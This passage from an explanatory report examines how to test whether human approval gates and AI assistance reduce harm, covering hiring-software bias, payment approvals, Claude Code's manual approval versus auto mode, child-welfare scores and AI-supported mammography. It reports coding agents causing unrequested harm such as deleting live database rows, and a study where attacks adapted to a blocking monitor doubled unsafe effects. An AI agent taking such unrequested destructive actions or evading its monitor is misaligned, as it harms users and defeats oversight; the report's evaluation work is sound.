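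Judging first also doesn't remove the reviewer's own bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field study by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding names. Hiding names from reviewers is a sensible precaution, but when Jobindex did this, its recruiters still contacted proportionally fewer women.

The employer should compare selection rates between demographic groups at each step from the advert to the offer, and do so separately for the software's recommendations and the final human decisions. If a gap appears in the recommendations, the software needs correcting. If it appears only after review, the reviewers may be introducing it.

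One overall ratio can hide differences between jobs. At Jobindex, the ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Ratios from small groups can also mislead. If a fair process selects an average of 22.5 percent of each of two 50-person groups, one group's selection rate will fall below four fifths of the other's about half the time by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

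The employer needs data on group membership for this, but reviewers shouldn't see it. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. Continuing to collect the data but hiding it from recruiters would have been easier.

Both large experiments support monitoring indirectly, because biased software changed people's choices in ways they couldn't easily detect in individual cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring of results and clearer guidance on when to override AI. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also wanted such guidance, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The researchers didn't test whether the guidance or feedback would reduce discrimination.

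Rejected applicants should be able to ask for a person to reconsider, because they may know something that neither the software nor a sampled review will reveal, such as a foreign qualification that the software failed to recognise. The rejection message should say that software was involved, give the main reason and explain how to appeal. The person reviewing the appeal should read the original application without seeing the score and have the authority to put the applicant back into the process.

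None of these studies tested appeals, so the case for them rests mainly on fairness to the individual and, in some places, on the law. The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many rejections were wrong, since most people probably won't appeal and those who do aren't a random sample. The timing of an appeal matters more than its form. If the company fills all ten posts the day after it sends the rejections, a successful appeal can't lead to one of those jobs. The company should therefore leave a week or two between the rejections and the first offer.

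## Testing whether a gate reduces harm

An organisation can easily count the actions its reviewers refused, but measuring how much harm the approval gate prevented is harder because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the gate.

### Why refusals don't measure prevented harm

Suppose a clerk refuses 340 of 10,000 payments. Some of the 340 were harmless, and some were fraudulent but the bank would have stopped them anyway. A few came back a week later and a colleague approved them. The company can't tell from the number of refusals alone whether the gate saved it a lot of money or only annoyed its suppliers.

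The company usually can't settle the matter by looking at the outcomes of refused payments, because those payments were never made. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Its example is a judge who either requires cash bail from an arrested person or releases them without it. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without it.

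Refusals can also understate what a gate does. A fraudster who knows that someone phones about every changed account may not bother to send an invoice, and then the clerk has nothing to refuse. On the other hand, staff who count on the clerk may prepare payments less carefully. The comparison therefore has to cover all the harm that occurs:

**harm prevented = harm per 1,000 proposed actions without the gate − harm per 1,000 proposed actions with it**

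Harm includes the effects of refusals and delays, such as a supplier stopping deliveries after a late payment. The company also has to specify what would happen without the gate. If an automated check would take over, the company should compare the gate with that check. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, human approval would have added less than one percentage point to what the automated check stopped.

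### What an ungated group reveals

Suppose the company picks 10,000 small payments at random to go out without approval, and sends another 10,000 to the clerk. It later checks which payments were wrong.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payments proposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 0 | 340 |
| Sent, and later found to be wrong | 100 | 60 |

Because the choice was random, about 100 of the gated payments should have been wrong too. Only 60 wrong ones went out, so the clerk stopped about 40, and the other 300 refusals were of correct payments. The estimated catch rate is therefore 40 percent and the false refusal rate 3 percent, although nobody learned whether any particular refused payment was wrong. With so few wrong payments, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 56 percent.

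Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a more general result for trials in which a person decides every case but sees a recommendation in only some of them. Some outcomes are unknown in both groups. But the harmful cases that the person lets through are visible in both, and random assignment makes the total number of harmful cases about equal, so the group that lets fewer through must have stopped more. The same reasoning works for harmless cases, so researchers can measure the difference in error rates between the groups, but not either rate by itself.

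The method assumes that the assignment affects outcomes only through the decision. A supplier that discovers nobody checks its invoices might start padding them, which would violate that assumption.

### A test procedure

Testing should start with seeded test cases, because they are cheap and work for any action, even an irreversible one. The cases should cover each kind of harm the company worries about.

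The company can use the resulting catch rate to estimate how much harm the gate prevents. If five fraudulent account changes arrive in a year and the clerk catches 40 percent of the seeded ones, the gate probably stops about two. The company then has to subtract any that another safeguard would have stopped.

The company can also randomly assign some low-risk actions to skip the gate. Payments under €300 to regular suppliers are a good choice, because the company can recover most mistakes on the next invoice. It is better to assign whole suppliers than single payments, because a payment that the clerk refuses on Monday could otherwise go out ungated when someone resubmits it on Tuesday. The company also needs to track the clerk's workload, since taking away half the requests may make the clerk more careful with the rest.

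Leaving a group of cases ungated would be reckless for large payments to new accounts and unfair to families whose housing benefit is at stake. In such cases, the organisation can randomly assign cases to two different safeguards, such as the present gate and a stricter automated check. If it can't randomise, it can introduce the gate at different times in different offices, as happened with the job test that Hoffman and colleagues studied. Comparing organisations that chose approval with ones that didn't gives much weaker evidence. DORA's survey, for example, couldn't show whether heavy approval or poor performance came first.

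Results for small payments may not hold for large ones, since a clerk presumably looks harder at €80,000 than at €80.

The company must then follow both groups in the same way and for the same length of time. A duplicate payment shows up at the end of the month, but the company may discover a payment to a fraudster only when the real supplier complains, perhaps two months later. Whoever classifies the outcomes shouldn't know which payments went through the gate.

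Finally, the company should write down before the test what result would make it keep, change or remove the gate. A rule might look like this:

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The whole plausible range for the catch rate is above the break-even rate | Keep the gate |
| The whole range is below the break-even rate | Replace or remove the gate |
| The range includes the break-even rate | Add seeded cases, up to 400, then choose the cheaper option |
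| Ungated payments lose more than €5,000 in a month | Restore the gate at once |

Without such a rule, a manager who likes the gate can keep testing until a week's results favor it, and one embarrassing payment can decide the question for everyone else. The rule should also state when to repeat the test, such as after a change in software or staff.

### How many cases a test needs

For a catch rate *p* measured with *n* seeded cases, the margin of error is approximately:

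**1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With 100 seeded cases and a measured catch rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is 9.8 points, so the true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. With 25 cases the margin is about 20 points, and with 400 it is about 5. Seeding 100 cases at eight per working day takes two and a half weeks.

Waiting for real harmful actions takes far longer. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, the company needs about 100,000 proposals to collect 100 harmful ones. At 200 proposals a day, that takes 500 working days, or roughly two years, and the company would still have to find the harmful actions its clerk approved.

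A hundred test cases are enough to answer only one question, such as how well clerks perform on average. If only ten of the cases involve changed accounts, the test gives little information about how well clerks catch them. If ten clerks review ten cases each, the test gives a usable average but hardly any information about an individual clerk. The cases also have to resemble real harm, because a larger sample won't fix a test that is too easy.

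A trial with an ungated group needs even more actions. The table gives the number of actions needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gate's effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Harmful actions without the gate | Gate prevents half of them | Gate prevents 14 percent of them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 74,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 740,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 7.4 million |

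Few companies could run the trials in the bottom row. For harm that rare, the practical way to estimate the gate's effect is to multiply the seeded catch rate by a rough guess at the base rate.

A quiet ungated group is also less reassuring than it seems. If 3,000 payments go out without approval and none turns out to be harmful, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of actions.)

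### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared the harm in real use of Claude Code under manual approval and under auto mode, its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change confined to the user's workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

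Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Different flagging rates alone could reverse the ranking, as they do in the following example, where the first three rows are invented.

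| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

The flagging could equally make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. Anthropic also gives no session counts. The difference could plausibly be chance with 200 flagged sessions in each mode, but it would be clear with 2,000.

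Users also chose their own mode. Developers who work on live databases have more reason to approve each command by hand and more opportunity to do level 7 damage, so manual approval could look worse because of the work people use it for.

The grading is also in doubt because Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with the model's grades. If the grader misjudges what a user authorised in the same way as auto mode's classifier, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

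Even a perfect version of this comparison wouldn't show how much harm manual approval prevents, because both groups had a safeguard. Without one, the rate might have been 7 percent or 20 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how much harm occurred in sessions with permission prompts switched off. Both the comparison and the experiment on 1,053 testers do suggest that auto mode is probably a better safeguard than manual approval for ordinary programming.

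### A monitor that blocks actions

Hossain and colleagues compared harm with and without a software safeguard. The safeguard was the monitoring program that supplies the consequence statements for their approval screen. In this test, the program blocked actions itself, and no one read the statements.

Hossain and colleagues used 24 attack scenarios kept out of the monitor's development, each paired with a matching harmless task. Two agents built on small open models ran each attack and each harmless task five times, for 120 runs of each kind per agent. Each run had two versions that were identical up to the first critical action. From that point, one version approved every action, while the other blocked any action that the monitor judged a violation or lacked the evidence to judge.

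| | Everything approved | Monitor blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks with an unsafe effect, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 (43.3%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| Attacks with an unsafe effect, Qwen3-8B | 58 (48.3%) | 7 (5.8%) |
| Harmless tasks completed, Llama-3.1-8B | 104 | 100 |
| Harmless tasks completed, Qwen3-8B | 110 | 106 |

This is the right kind of comparison, and the effect is large, but its size depends on the attacks. When Hossain and colleagues adapted the attacks to the monitor, unsafe effects with the first agent doubled to 12 in 120 runs. When the monitor could see only part of what the agent did, unsafe effects occurred in eight runs, but the agent completed only 77 percent of its harmless tasks. Five runs of one scenario resemble each other, so 120 runs give less information than 120 different attacks would.

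Whether a gate is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks occur. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a gate with the same rates would prevent about 0.4 unsafe effects per 1,000 runs and leave about 33 harmless tasks unfinished. That could still be worthwhile for a bank, but probably not for someone sorting holiday photographs.

The test provides no evidence about human approval. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person only when the monitor lacks evidence, but they haven't tried this.

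### Child-welfare screeners and wrong risk scores

People sometimes stop software from causing harm. The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

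Some time later, the county discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen. For reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the results were:

| Displayed score | Reports investigated | Investigated reports that led to services |
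|---|---:|---:|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If the workers had followed only the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They also handled the worst errors well. Among reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label, workers were as likely to investigate those with a displayed score more than 12 points too low as those that had the label.

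Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They still investigated the families in 57 percent of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all the reports it labelled mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, where the family history was correct. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, the kind of experience Bainbridge feared automation would erode. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether workers hired later would do as well.

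The evidence is also limited because most of the scoring errors were small. The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a child. The agency itself decides whether to open a case for services, and does so only after an investigation, so the study can't show what happened to the children whose reports the workers set aside.

A later trial avoided that last gap by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly chose the reports for which teams of about five workers could consult a similar risk score. The trial covered 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in the group with the score, although workers investigated about the same share of reports in both groups.

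That result shows the benefit of giving workers an algorithm's score. Testing a gate, which adds human review to an algorithm's decisions, would mean comparing workers who have the score with the algorithm deciding alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't include an algorithm-only group because it was legally and practically infeasible, so they estimated how one would have done and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. This estimate relies more on assumptions than the 21 percent figure does.

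The bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues also provides evidence against leaving decisions to software. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25 percent of those cases, compared with about 30 percent of the cases where it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation didn't noticeably improve the judge's decisions. But following it automatically would have produced more errors, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge, so the results could differ in another courtroom.

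### People and AI together, on average

Those examples are encouraging, but in experiments people more often make good software worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at a gate.

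People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

For a gate, the question is what happens when a person joins software that could act alone, and that depended on who was better at the task. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 compared with people alone. One of the studies illustrates this with the same AI accuracy on two tasks:

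| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. That would fit the Allegheny workers, who had correct family histories when the tool didn't.

The overall loss may not be stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark is also a little too strict, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly due to luck. A combination that is truly as good as the better party will therefore tend to score slightly below the benchmark.

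The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

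AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Extraction errors could shift the averages, though it would take many errors to turn a clear loss into a gain. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

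Neither analysis shows whether a particular gate prevents harm, because both average over very different tasks and most performance measures count all errors equally. A clerk who wrongly refuses twenty small payments but stops one theft of €50,000 lowers the pipeline's accuracy while saving the company money. Still, the averages are a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a decision, especially where the software already decides better than the person.

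### Fewer second readings in Swedish breast screening

The strongest test of reducing human review comes from medicine. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University notes that these radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reader.

The trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of mammograms fell into each level. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists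 were instructed to switch the marks on only after reading the image themselves. They saw the risk score from the start, however.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This gets around much of the selective labels problem, because a cancer that the readers missed will often come to light later in either group. It also takes years to measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final result:

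| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and screening caught more cancers without more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the new method wasn't much worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than with the standard method, and had calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a larger increase. The plausible range for the difference ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, just inside the limit.

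At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support removing human review. The equivalent for a payment company would be to have one clerk review every payment and require a second signature only on the riskiest tenth. That would copy only part of the method, because the software also helped the radiologists find cancers, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A company that dropped the second signature without giving the remaining clerk better information might get a worse result.

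Other differences also matter. The 16 radiologists were specialists who knew they were looking for cancer, and most of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The software had one narrow task and produced a well-calibrated score. Tumours also don't change in response to the rule for which images get a single reader, whereas a fraudster could discover that payments under a certain amount need only one signature and keep payments below that amount.

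The trial's design is easier to apply to payment approvals than its result. A company could randomly assign suppliers to need one signature or two, decide in advance how much extra loss it would tolerate, and count the frauds discovered over the following months. If frauds were about as rare as interval cancers and the company wanted the same 20 percent limit, it would need around 100,000 payments, and more if a few large suppliers accounted for most of the payments.
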